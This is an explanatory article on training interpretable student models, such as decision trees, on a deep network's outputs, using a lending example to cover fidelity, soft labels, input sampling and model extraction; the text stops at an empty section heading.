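# Using a deep network as an oracle to train interpretable models

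## Training a simple model on a network's answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs come close to the right answers on known examples. Deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of weights in turn, predict accurately on many tasks, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why a particular input led to a particular output.

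Without analyzing a deep network's weights, a researcher can run many inputs through it, record the outputs, and fit a much simpler model to the input-output pairs. The simpler model might be a decision tree with a dozen questions, a sum of a few curves, or an equation. It is an *interpretable function* if it is small and plain enough for a person to follow from input to output.

*Distillation* means training a simple model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of an accurate but opaque model, the *teacher*. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) writes the aim as g(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the teacher and g is the student. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) gave an earlier version of the task, which is to take a trained network and its training data and produce a description that people can understand and that classifies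 cases as the network does. Craven and Shavlik called the network an *oracle* when it is used to answer queries. The oracle's answers always match the network's outputs, but they can still be wrong about the world.

### The procedure, step by step

Take a lender who wants to predict which borrowers will repay.

1. **Train an accurate network.** The lender fits it to past loans with known outcomes and checks it on loans that it kept out of the training data.
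2. **Choose inputs.** These can be the old loan records, new applications whose outcome nobody knows yet, or artificial records that a program makes up. The distribution that they come from is the *query distribution*, and the lender has no evidence that the student matches the network on applicants unlike those in it.
3. **Record the network's answers.** Each answer is an *oracle label*. It can be a bare class such as "will repay" (a hard label) or a probability or score (a soft label).
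4. **Fit a readable student.** The lender picks a type of model and a limit on its size, then fits it to the oracle labels. In the basic version the true outcomes play no part in this step.
5. **Measure agreement.** The lender compares the two models on inputs that the student did not see during fitting.
6. **Use the student**, either in place of the network or as a description of it.

Before step 2, the lender must also decide how much of the network's behaviour the student should imitate. A *global* student imitates the network over the whole range of inputs. A *local* student imitates it only near one case, such as one refused applicant, on the assumption that a simple function can often approximate a complicated one over a small region. The best-known local method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a single input, runs them through the network, and fits a small model to the results,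 giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. Ras and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a local explanation still holds for a new case outside that neighbourhood.

### Agreeing with the network and being right

Research on this subject uses two main scores. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases on which a model's output matches the true outcome. *Fidelity* is the share on which the simple model's output matches the network's. Craven and Shavlik defined both this way for classification.

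Here are five past loans, invented for illustration. The student is a single rule that predicts default if the borrower's income is below 30,000 or the borrower has missed two or more payments, and predicts repayment otherwise.

| Borrower | Income | Missed payments | Network predicts | Student predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 0 | repay | repay | repaid |
| B | 24,000 | 3 | default | default | defaulted |
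| C | 41,000 | 1 | repay | repay | defaulted |
| D | 27,000 | 0 | repay | default | repaid |
| E | 35,000 | 2 | default | default | defaulted |

The student agrees with the network on four of the five borrowers, so its fidelity is 80%. The network is right about four and the student about three, so their accuracies are 80% and 60%. Both models are wrong about borrower C, but their agreement still raises the fidelity score.

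If the lender refined the student until it matched the network on D as well, fidelity would rise to 100% and accuracy to 80%, but the student would still get C wrong. Ba and Caruana point out in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes exactly the same predictions and mistakes. The student can only be wrong where the network is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate on a set of cases is at most the network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. In the table, that limit is 20% plus 20%, or 40%, which is the student's actual error rate.

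### Why not fit the simple model to the data directly?

The lender already has real outcomes for past loans, so training a network first needs a justification. Fitting a small tree directly to those outcomes would be easier and would avoid copying the network's errors.

The oldest argument for training a simple model on a network's answers is empirical. Craven and Shavlik compared networks with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees from data, on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, identifying two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks were more accurate on all four, by margins from 3 percentage points (votes) to 13.5 (heart disease). Trees extracted from the networks were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every problem. On heart disease, the network scored 84.5%, the extracted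 tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%. The extracted tree's advantage was only about one point on the DNA problem with the larger data set, and it was not statistically significant on the smaller one. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer, and the heart-disease data had only 303 patients. The results are evidence that training a tree on a network's answers can make it more accurate, but they don't show how often it does.

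A program that builds a decision tree splits the data at each question, so it must choose the questions near the bottom using the few examples that reach them. With 303 patients, a question four levels down may depend on only twenty. A trained network removes this shortage because it can label any number of new inputs with little computing. Craven and Shavlik's program used at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, to choose each question.

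However, the extra labels add no new facts about who repays, because all their information about repayment comes from the loans the lender used to train the network. They give the student many more examples of the pattern the network found, and if that pattern is wrong, the examples repeat the error.

Ba and Caruana found a related effect with networks as students. On a speech-recognition task, a shallow network with about 12 million weights misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when trained on the original labels. A shallow network of about the same size, trained on the outputs of a group of nine deep networks, got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a deep network of that size. The small model could therefore represent the better function, but the usual training procedure had failed to find it from the original data. The student still did worse than its teacher, which got 18.5% wrong, and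 Ba and Caruana attributed the gap to a lack of unlabelled data. Their result only partly carries over to trees and formulas, because a tree with fifteen questions may be too small to represent a function as complicated as one that a network with 12 million weights can learn.

Training a simple model on a network's answers also has little point when the network is no more accurate than a simple model fitted directly to the data. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that on many practical problems several quite different models predict about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They also survey methods that search for the best small tree or rule list directly from the data. A lender who wants to deploy a simple model should therefore fit one to the raw outcomes first. If it predicts as well as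 the network, the lender has little reason to train another on the network's answers for deployment.

### Replacing the network or describing it

Once the student is trained, the lender can replace the network with it, or keep the network and use the student to describe how the network behaves. The same tree may work for either purpose, but it can fail at each in very different ways.

If the student replaces the network, people can read the rule that makes the decisions, so they don't have to wonder whether the explanation is faithful. A refused applicant can trace the refusal to a line in the tree, and an auditor can spot a bad line and have it changed. Vidal and Ferry quote a slogan for this advantage: "understandable models have understandable flaws." But the student may predict less accurately. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-again Tree Ensembles*, warn that replacing a complex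 model with an approximate copy can change its predictive performance. For teachers made of many decision trees, they could compute a single tree that behaves identically on every possible input, but they considered only approximate methods realistic for neural networks. The most important test before such a swap is the student's accuracy on real outcomes. Fidelity to the network is a means to that accuracy, and departing from the network is an improvement where the student is right.

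That last point reverses when the network still makes the lending decisions. If a different student predicted that borrower C would default, it would be correct about C but would not match the network's answer, so it would describe the network less accurately than the student in the table does. Such mismatches can harm applicants. Someone who read the student's rule would tell people with incomes under 30,000 not to apply, including borrower D, whom the network would have approved.

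A student can also match the network's outputs for different reasons. Both models predict that borrower E will default. The student's prediction rests on two missed payments, but the network's may rest on E's income, or on some combination of variables that the student never uses. Ras and colleagues therefore treat the student's explanation as a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label, and add that a student gives no deep insight into the network's internal workings. Vidal and Ferry count such stand-in models among the explanations that can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. If several small trees match the network about equally well but use different variables, a lender can manipulate the explanation by publishing the tree that omits a variable it wants to hide.

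*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) distinguishes two goals of machine learning: performing a task and discovering something about the data. A readable student model can help with discovery because it may reveal a relationship that nobody had noticed. But that relationship is first a fact about the network, and someone still has to check it against the data before treating it as a fact about borrowers or patients.

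### Where the method came from

Researchers were turning trained networks into readable statements before deep learning. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has revived in recent years along with concern about opaque models.

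A taxonomy from 1995 sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internals, and its terms are still used. *Decompositional* methods examine the network's weights. For each internal unit, they search for combinations of inputs that are sufficient to activate it, write each combination as a rule, and then chain the rules from the network's inputs to its output. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Some hybrids, called *eclectic*, examine the internal units but state their rules in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

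The advantage of reading the weights is that the rules describe the network's internal workings. But decompositional methods assume that each unit is more or less either on or off after training, and many early ones required a special architecture or training method. Craven and Shavlik reported that even the methods without such requirements typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Pedagogical methods, which use only the network's outputs, avoid these problems. They work on any model that returns an answer, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret, but they cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Distillation into readable students, as described in the six steps above, is a pedagogical method.

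*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) changed the approach to rule extraction. Earlier programs had searched through possible rules. Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that the learner could query its target, the trained network, at will. Their later program TREPAN, which produced the extracted trees in the comparison above, applied the same idea to decision trees.

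Breiman and Shang, working in statistics, developed a similar procedure in 1996 without a neural network. According to Vidal and colleagues, Breiman and Shang used a large collection of decision trees to create a new data set, then grew a single tree from that data that was nearly as accurate as the whole collection. They called it a born-again tree.

In the next decade, the motive shifted from readability to reducing computation. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced *model compression* in 2006. According to Ba and Caruana, the compressed models were small neural networks with a thousandth of the parameters of the model collections they imitated, and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on that work and named the技technique "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their test on images of handwritten digits, a large network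 made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74.

Hinton and his colleagues wanted models that needed little enough computation to serve very many users, and their student was another neural network, about as hard to interpret as its teacher. Much of the evidence that distillation works also comes from students that are neural networks. It supports the claim that a teacher's outputs make good training targets, but it doesn't show how much of a network's skill fits into a model that a person can follow.

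## What a network's labels add to the original data

The record of a past loan lists the outcome only as repaid or defaulted. For the same borrower, a trained network can estimate the chance of repayment, such as 0.7. A student can learn more from this estimate than from the loan records, even though everything in it came from those records, because each outcome depends partly on luck and a good network has averaged much of the luck out over many similar borrowers.

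### Classes, probabilities and logits

Most classification networks first compute a score for each class, called a *logit*, and then convert the logits into probabilities. Suppose a lender uses a network that gives one applicant logits of 6 for repaying on time, 4 for repaying late and −3 for defaulting. The lender can use the highest-scoring class ("on time") as a hard label, or it can use the three probabilities or the three logits as a soft label. If the network's owner reveals only that class, the lender can get only hard labels.

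The usual conversion from logits to probabilities is the *softmax* function. Hinton and his colleagues added a *temperature*, T, to it:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the network's logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. At the ordinary setting, T = 1, the applicant's probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0001. At T = 5, they are 0.545, 0.365 and 0.090. Raising the temperature keeps the classes in the same order but evens out their probabilities, so unlikely classes have more influence on training.

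The student has logits of its own, zᵢ, and the same formula with the same T converts them into probabilities qᵢ. The training program then adjusts the student to reduce the *cross-entropy* between the two sets of probabilities:

L_soft = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the network's. With a hard label, one pᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0, so the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the chosen class. Many training programs also include the true outcomes, through a second cross-entropy term and a weight α between 0 and 1:

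L = α T² L_soft + (1 − α) L_true

The factor T² is there because raising the temperature weakens the soft term's effect on the student's logits by roughly that amount.

The other common loss skips the probabilities and compares logits directly, as Ba and Caruana did:

L_logit = ½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)²

At very high temperatures, distillation with soft labels turns into matching logits. The slope of L_soft with respect to zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large, the exponents are small, so exp(x) is close to 1 + x. The slope is then approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where N is the number of classes and each set of logits is assumed to average zero. This is the slope of the squared error, up to a constant factor.

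*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a network that assigns a picture probabilities of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". Cross-entropy at T = 1 practically ignores the last two, and Liu and colleagues prefer logits because they preserve this information. But logits can also give it too much weight. On the logit scale, cow and car are 6.9 units apart and dog and cat only 2.2, so a small tree fitted to logits may use up its few splits on a distinction that never changes a prediction.

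### Why an estimated probability can be a better target than the outcome

Suppose 20 past borrowers, each with a true 0.7 chance of repaying, end up in the same leaf of a decision tree (an end point where the tree makes its prediction). A tree fitted to the outcomes predicts the share of the 20 who repaid. The standard error of that share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so shares of 0.6 and 0.8 would both be unsurprising. If the network's probability for these borrowers is 0.75, it is off by only 0.05 and is a better target than the outcomes. If it is 0.85, it is off by 0.15 and the outcomes are usually the better target.

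The comparison also depends on how many borrowers reach the leaf. The observed share becomes more reliable as cases accumulate, but the network's error stays the same however many cases it labels. A network that is off by 0.05 has a lower average squared error than the observed share in leaves with fewer than 84 borrowers, while one that is off by 0.15 has a lower error only in leaves with fewer than ten. A network's labels are therefore most useful near the bottom of a tree, where few cases remain.

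Luck also affects which questions go into the tree. Suppose a question splits the 20 borrowers into two groups of ten but has no bearing on repayment. The groups' repayment rates will still differ by chance, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a tree-growing program can easily select the question. With accurate probabilities as labels, both groups average 0.7, and splitting on the question doesn't improve the tree's predictions.

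*A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of this argument. If an ideal teacher outputs the true probability of each class for every input, training the student on those probabilities gives the same average loss as training on outcomes, but the loss varies less between samples of data. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. Outcomes vary partly because borrowers have different chances of repaying, and partly because borrowers with the same chance have different luck. If half the borrowers in a leaf have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.5 chance, the variance of a single outcome is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the different chances and 0.17 comes from luck and would be removed by using the true probabilities as labels.

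Real networks only estimate the true probabilities, so training the student on their estimates reduces variance but adds some bias. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error in terms of the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones.

This means that the most accurate network is not always the best teacher. Two networks can be equally accurate because both predict that the borrowers in the first example will repay, even though one gives a probability of 0.72 and the other 0.99. The first is off by 0.02 and the second by 0.29, which is far more than the error from 20 outcomes. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that teachers with probabilities closer to the true ones produced more accurate students and steadier training. It recommends Bayesian networks, which account for uncertainty in their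 weights, because their probabilities tend to be more reliable.

*Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that the variance argument does not explain why the student's accuracy should improve, as opposed to its probabilities. The objection has some force, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability. In the leaf where each borrower has a 0.7 chance of repaying, a majority of the 20 will default only about 2% of the time, so better labels would rarely change the prediction. Where the true chance is 0.55, a majority will default about 25% of the time. Any gain in accuracy should therefore come mainly from close cases like these.

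### Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of extra inputs

An early test was *Simplifying OCR Neural Networks with Oracle Learning* (Menke and Martinez, 2003). Its method, "oracle learning", was distillation with soft labels and a smaller network as the student. A large teacher network learned from the hand labels for all, a quarter, an eighth or a twentieth of 400,000 training images of letters and digits, then labelled all 400,000 for the students. Menke and Martinez compared each student with a network of the same size trained directly on the available hand labels. Over 90 experiments, the students' error was 11.40% lower on average. *Artificial Neural Network Simplification through Oracle Learning* (Menke, 2002) had reported a 15.16% reduction on spoken digits.

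Most of the improvement in character recognition came from the additional images. When only a twentieth of the images had hand labels, the students' error was 17.75% lower than with direct training. When every image had a hand label, both methods used the same images, and the students' error was only 2.45% lower. The second figure better measures what the network's labels contribute on their own. It may be small because there is little doubt which character a clear image shows, so the hand label is already close to the true probability. Loan repayment is much less certain, so by the variance argument, the benefit should be larger there.

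Menke and Martinez's students were smaller networks, which people still could not read. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary decision trees. They trained each tree on the original inputs, with a network's logits in place of the true classes, and chose each question to reduce the squared error on all the logits at once. A softmax then converted the tree's outputs into probabilities. On handwritten digits, a tree ten questions deep reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the better of two trees fitted to the true classes. On Connect-4 positions, the figures were 73.4% and 70.4%. At the depths they tried, six to ten questions, the advantage over the better tree fitted to the true classes ranged from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

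Both kinds of tree learned from the same inputs, so extra data cannot explain the advantage. Some of the advantage may come from the rule for choosing questions, which changed along with the labels. The trees were still far less accurate than their teacher networks, which scored 99.3% on the digits and 86.6% on Connect-4.

### Labels for cases that the network has already seen

A network's soft labels may add nothing for the student if they are computed on the network's original training cases, as in Liu and colleagues' work. A network that has memorized those cases gives a probability near 1 to the recorded outcome of every past loan, so its labels just repeat the outcomes, including the effects of luck.

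The problem is most severe with *tabular foundation models*. A developer trains such a network once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. To apply it to a new problem, a lender feeds in a table of past loans and their outcomes, called the network's *context*, along with a new applicant's details. The network then returns a probability without changing its weights. These models are accurate but slow, so developers have begun to distil them. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a proprietary program that turns the company's model into a small network or a collection of trees. The company reports that most of the accuracy survives in tests on data sets it chose.

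Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, explain why the obvious way of labelling fails for these teachers. If a loan is already in the context, its outcome is there too, and the network can simply copy it. They give the example of a problem with five classes, where such a model typically puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the recorded class for rows in its context. For other rows, it spreads a meaningful share over two or three classes. Their remedy is *out-of-fold labelling*:

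1. Divide the labelled rows into five groups, or folds, with about the same mix of classes in each.
2. Give the network four of the groups as context and record its probabilities for the rows in the fifth.
3. Repeat this with a different group left out each time, until every row has a probability that the network computed without access to that row's outcome.
4. Fit the student to the collected probabilities.

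The same precaution makes sense for networks that learn in the ordinary way. According to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* had already introduced it under the name *cross-fitting*, together with a correction to the loss for the teacher's bias. Cross-fitting suits a student that will replace the network. Out-of-fold labels are less suitable for a student meant to describe a network that stays in use, because they come from five versions of the teacher, each trained on four-fifths of the data, and not from the network that makes the real decisions.

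Tanna and colleagues tested the procedure on 153 data sets. They measured performance by AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best teacher, TabICLv2, averaged 0.908. Its students were XGBoost models, which combine hundreds of decision trees, and they averaged 0.882. When fitted directly to the true labels, XGBoost averaged 0.872 and CatBoost, a similar program, averaged 0.876.

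The improvement over CatBoost is small and uneven. The students beat CatBoost on 51% of the data sets, though their average win (0.021) was larger than their average loss (0.010). Their advantage averaged 0.011 on tables with 21 or fewer input variables and only 0.001 on wider ones. Tanna and colleagues ran each setup once. They also did not tune CatBoost to each data set, and doing so might close the gap.

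These students are not interpretable. Each can contain 300 trees that are up to six questions deep, for as many as 19,200 leaves in total. Tanna and colleagues wanted speed, and a student took 1.9 milliseconds where the teacher took 151. Their results suggest that a network's labels can improve models made of trees, but provide no evidence about a single tree that someone could read.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is evidence against soft labels. With neural networks as students, removing the soft-label term from the loss raised the average AUC on five data sets from 0.829 to 0.863. According to the paper's formula, the recorded outcomes were then the only targets, and the teacher's probabilities only set each case's weight. Tanna and colleagues conclude that hard labels are good enough for clean tables with few variables, but their tree-based students gained most from the teacher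 on those same tables. Five data sets are too few to settle the question, so a lender has reason to try both kinds of label before choosing one.

### Errors that the student inherits

One of Tanna and colleagues' 153 data sets concerns internet advertisements and has 1,558 input variables. CatBoost scored 0.978 on it, the teacher 0.972 and the student 0.950. The student therefore had the teacher's deficit of 0.006 relative to CatBoost, plus a further 0.022.

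Tanna and colleagues advise choosing the teacher with the highest AUC, and claim that better teachers produced better students of every type they tried. Their full results support this claim for the tree-based students but not for the neural networks. TabICLv2 had the highest AUC of the teachers, but its neural-network students averaged 0.842, slightly below those of two weaker teachers (0.846 and 0.845).

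Extra labels help with random variation in the teacher's answers, such as when a language model gives different answers to the same input, but they don't correct errors the teacher makes consistently. For linear regression, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that when k answers are averaged per input, the variance of the labels falls in proportion to 1/k.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed what happens when the teacher cannot represent part of the truth. In their mathematical model, the true function, the teacher and the student are all simple networks, and the true function depends on a factor missing from the teacher. They proved that strengthening this factor does not change the student's error in imitating the teacher but steadily raises its error about the truth. In their calculations, enlarging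 the student barely changed the gap between these two errors. The lender is in a similar position if its network has no data on local unemployment. The student may imitate the network perfectly and still miss any effect unemployment has on repayment.

The relation between the errors can be written exactly. Let E stand for half the average squared difference between two functions. Then, rearranging a formula of Hara and Hino's:

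E(truth, student) = E(truth, teacher) + E(teacher, student) + average of (truth − teacher) × (teacher − student)

As the student's predictions approach the teacher's, the last two terms shrink to zero and the student's error approaches the teacher's. The last term is negative when the student differs from the teacher in the direction of the truth. Suppose the true chance of repayment is 0.70, the teacher predicts 0.85 and the student predicts 0.78. The student is off by 0.08. If the lender refines the student until it also predicts 0.85, it will match the teacher exactly, but its error will rise to 0.15.

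Whether a student can improve on its teacher depends largely on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Hara and Hino cite earlier studies of linear models in which the teacher's errors were random and a student with a well-chosen learning rate could end up closer to the truth than its teacher. Random errors point in different directions for different cases, so a simple student can average them out. But if the teacher has missed a factor, the student cannot recover it from the labels.

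The true outcomes do contain that information, which is a good reason to keep them in the loss. In the earlier example of the leaf with 20 borrowers, if the network is off by 0.15 and did not use their outcomes, the best weighted average gives about a third of the weight to the network's probability and the rest to the observed share. Its typical error is about 0.085, compared with 0.10 for the outcomes alone and 0.15 for the network alone. If the network is off by only 0.05, the best weight on its probability rises to about 80%. In practice the lender does not know how far off the network is, so it has to choose the weight by checking the resulting students against real outcomes held out of training.

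## Choosing the inputs to label and the variables the student uses

Suppose a network computes x² exactly and the student has to be a straight line. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is x − 1/6. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is the constant 1/3. The choice of inputs alone changes the student from a line that rises with x to a flat one.

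The usual formula for a least-squares line gives both results:

slope = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x)
intercept = mean(x²) − slope × mean(x)

Between 0 and 1, the covariance of x and x² and the variance of x are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Between −1 and 1, every positive x has a negative counterpart with the same square, so the covariance is zero and the best line is flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3. Each line fits badly outside the range it was fitted to. The average squared error of x − 1/6 is 0.006 between 0 and 1 but 0.67 between −1 and 1, where the flat line's error is 0.09.

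In general, if Q is the query distribution and G is the set of permitted students, the fitting program looks for

g_Q = the g in G that minimizes the average of loss(f(x), g(x)) over x drawn from Q

If G included x² itself, both ranges would produce the same student. The choice of Q matters because the student is too simple to match the network everywhere, as readable students nearly always are. The program therefore reduces errors where there are many queries by allowing them where there are few.

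A lender should therefore usually query the network on the kind of applicants who will face the decision. The main difficulty is finding enough of them.

### Real records

The easiest inputs to obtain are the network's own training records with the outcomes removed, since the lender already has them. They are realistic, but there may be too few to choose the lower questions of a tree, and the network may have memorized their outcomes. *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* says that reusing the training data is typical when fresh data is unavailable, and calls the resulting compression suboptimal.

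New records without known outcomes avoid both problems, and Menke and Martinez's largest gains came from such records. A lender could use recent applications, but these may differ from the loans that trained the network because they include people the lender would have refused. A student fitted to all applicants covers everyone who will face the decision, but some of the network's labels will be guesses that have never been checked against repayment records. When the teacher acts step by step, as a game-playing program does, the student's own moves also affect which inputs it receives.

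### Why artificial records have to be realistic

A program can make unlimited artificial records, most simply by drawing each variable separately from its values in the data. This destroys the relations between variables. The program may combine an age of 19 with 25 years of employment, and the network will still return a probability of repayment for this impossible person.

That probability is close to arbitrary, because many different functions fit a network's training examples equally well but differ elsewhere. For example, x² and x|x| are identical between 0 and 1 but have opposite signs below 0. If all the training data lies between 0 and 1, one network could learn x² and another x|x| with equal accuracy. A linear student trained on queries between 0 and 1 learns x − 1/6 from either network. If the queries instead range from −1 to 1, it learns the constant 1/3 from the x² network and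 the line 0.75x from the x|x| network.

Unrealistic records also take up some of the student's limited capacity. If a third of the queries describe impossible applicants, a tree with fifteen questions may use several of them on distinctions that are irrelevant to real applicants. The network's answers to these queries matter to someone who wants to know how it handles corrupted records, but that person needs to train a separate student.

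### Making realistic artificial records

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, made artificial data for their students with a procedure called MUNGE, which mixes each record with a similar one:

1. Take a real record and find its nearest neighbour in the data.
2. Go through the variables one at a time. Select each for change with probability p.
3. If a selected variable is a category, swap the two records' values. If it is a number, replace each record's value with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the other record's value. The standard deviation is the difference between the two values divided by a setting, s.
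4. Do this for every record, save the altered data, and start again from the original data until there are enough records.

Suppose a borrower who rents has an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000, and the nearest neighbour is a homeowner with an income of 44,000 and debts of 12,000. If s is 4 and the program selects income and housing but not debt, the first borrower becomes a homeowner with debts of 10,000 and an income of 44,000, give or take about 1,000. Because the two borrowers were already similar, the combined record probably describes a plausible person.

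The results depend on both settings. At p = 0 the program only copies the data. At p = 1 with a large s, each record almost turns into its neighbour, so the output is again close to a copy. A small s adds so much noise that the records stop being realistic. The distance measure also matters. The code in *Model Compression and MUNGE* is written for continuous variables scaled from 0 to 1. Without this scaling, a difference of 4,000 in income would outweigh a difference of two missed payments.

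Another approach is to fit a probability distribution to the records and draw new ones from it. A simple distribution is easy to fit but may miss relations between variables. *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* uses a more flexible generator, a network trained against a second one that learns to distinguish artificial records from real ones. The generator is another opaque model to train and check, and its mistakes affect the student.

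### Generating inputs where the tree needs them

A program that draws all its inputs before it starts to build a tree will still run short near the bottom. If one record in 1,000 reaches a leaf, only about ten of 10,000 artificial records will get there. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead generate new inputs for each leaf as the tree grows:

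1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs. Each component of the mixture has its own mean and spread for every variable and treats the variables as independent.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, draw n new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and record the teacher's class for each.
4. Find the question that best separates the classes in each leaf. Split the leaf where the improvement is largest, and return to step 3 until the tree reaches its size limit.

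The mixture makes step 3 quick. The conditions on a path reduce to a permitted range for each variable, from sᵢ to tᵢ. Component j, which has weight φⱼ in the whole mixture, gets a new weight inside that region:

new weight of j ∝ φⱼ × Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

Here μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the component's mean and standard deviation for variable i, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The program picks a component according to the new weights, then draws each variable from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the range. In the born-again method, by contrast, the program draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever misses the leaf. For a leaf that one input in 1,000 reaches, it would need about a million draws to keep 1,000. (TREPAN also generated its queries under the constraints of the path.)

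Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree-growing program, on twelve combinations of task and teacher. Their trees matched the teacher more closely on held-out real data in all twelve, though often only slightly. With neural networks as teachers on three medical data sets, their trees had fidelity scores of 0.956 against CART's 0.949, 0.997 against 0.964, and 0.842 against 0.820. These are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error into a number with a maximum of 1.

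The extra queries also made the trees more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a teacher made up of many decision trees, trained on only 404 patients to predict diabetes risk from 384 variables. They extracted ten trees with each method and measured how often two trees had the same question in the same place. With 2,000 samples per question, the share was 52%, compared with 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 samples, the shares were 67% and 25%. Even with 20,000 samples, two runs on the same teacher differed at about a third of their questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to present one tree as the explanation.

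Bastani and colleagues proved that, as n grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. The proof applies to inputs drawn from the fitted mixture. It doesn't guarantee that the mixture resembles real patients, or that choosing one question at a time produces the best tree of its size. A companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), lists more expressive input distributions as future work.

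### Explaining a network without any data

An outside auditor may receive a network but no records, because the records are confidential. The auditor then has to guess what the inputs look like, and a tree trained on guessed inputs can match the network poorly on real ones. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*. Their network predicted credit-card defaults from 23 variables for 30,000 clients in Taiwan. They drew artificial clients from a range of standard distributions, labelled them with the network, and fitted a tree. The tree matched the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but only 25.3% of the real ones.

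The tree first split clients by whether an earlier payment had exceeded 373,000. This divided the artificial clients well, but only six of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment. Nearly all the others fell into a single leaf that predicted default. An auditor with no real records would see only the 82.7%. More queries would not have exposed the problem, since Marton and colleagues found that using more than 10,000 artificial records did not improve fidelity.

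Their alternative, the I-Net, produces a tree without querying the network. They generate many artificial data sets, train a network on each, and save the weights. They then train the I-Net, which is also a network, to turn a set of weights into a tree. It outputs the variable and threshold for each question and the probability in each leaf. Training rewards trees that match the original network on its training data. An auditor who has the weights of a new network can then feed them in and get a tree immediately, but only if the network has the shape the I-Net was trained for.

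On eight real data sets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%. The best of three ways of sampling artificial records averaged 73.2%, though sampling did better than the I-Net on two of the data sets. On the credit-card data, the I-Net's tree matched the network on 75.8% of clients, but always predicting "no default" would have done about as well. The failed tree predicted default for practically everyone and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the opposite prediction would match about 75% of the time. The 25.3% was also unlucky, because the same way of sampling averaged 69.2% over ten attempts.

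The I-Net still requires choosing a distribution, but the choice is made when training the second network. An earlier version, trained on evenly spread data, averaged 50.7% on the same eight data sets. Most of the improvement to 86.2% came from artificial data sets that were more varied and more like real problems.

*Soft trees*, which weigh all the variables in every question, are more flexible than ordinary trees but much harder to read. With soft trees, the I-Net averaged 92.1% and the best sampling method 82.8%. The gap is smaller than with ordinary trees, as the x² example suggests it should be, because a more flexible student gives up less accuracy in one region to gain it in another.

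### Letting the network choose the training cases

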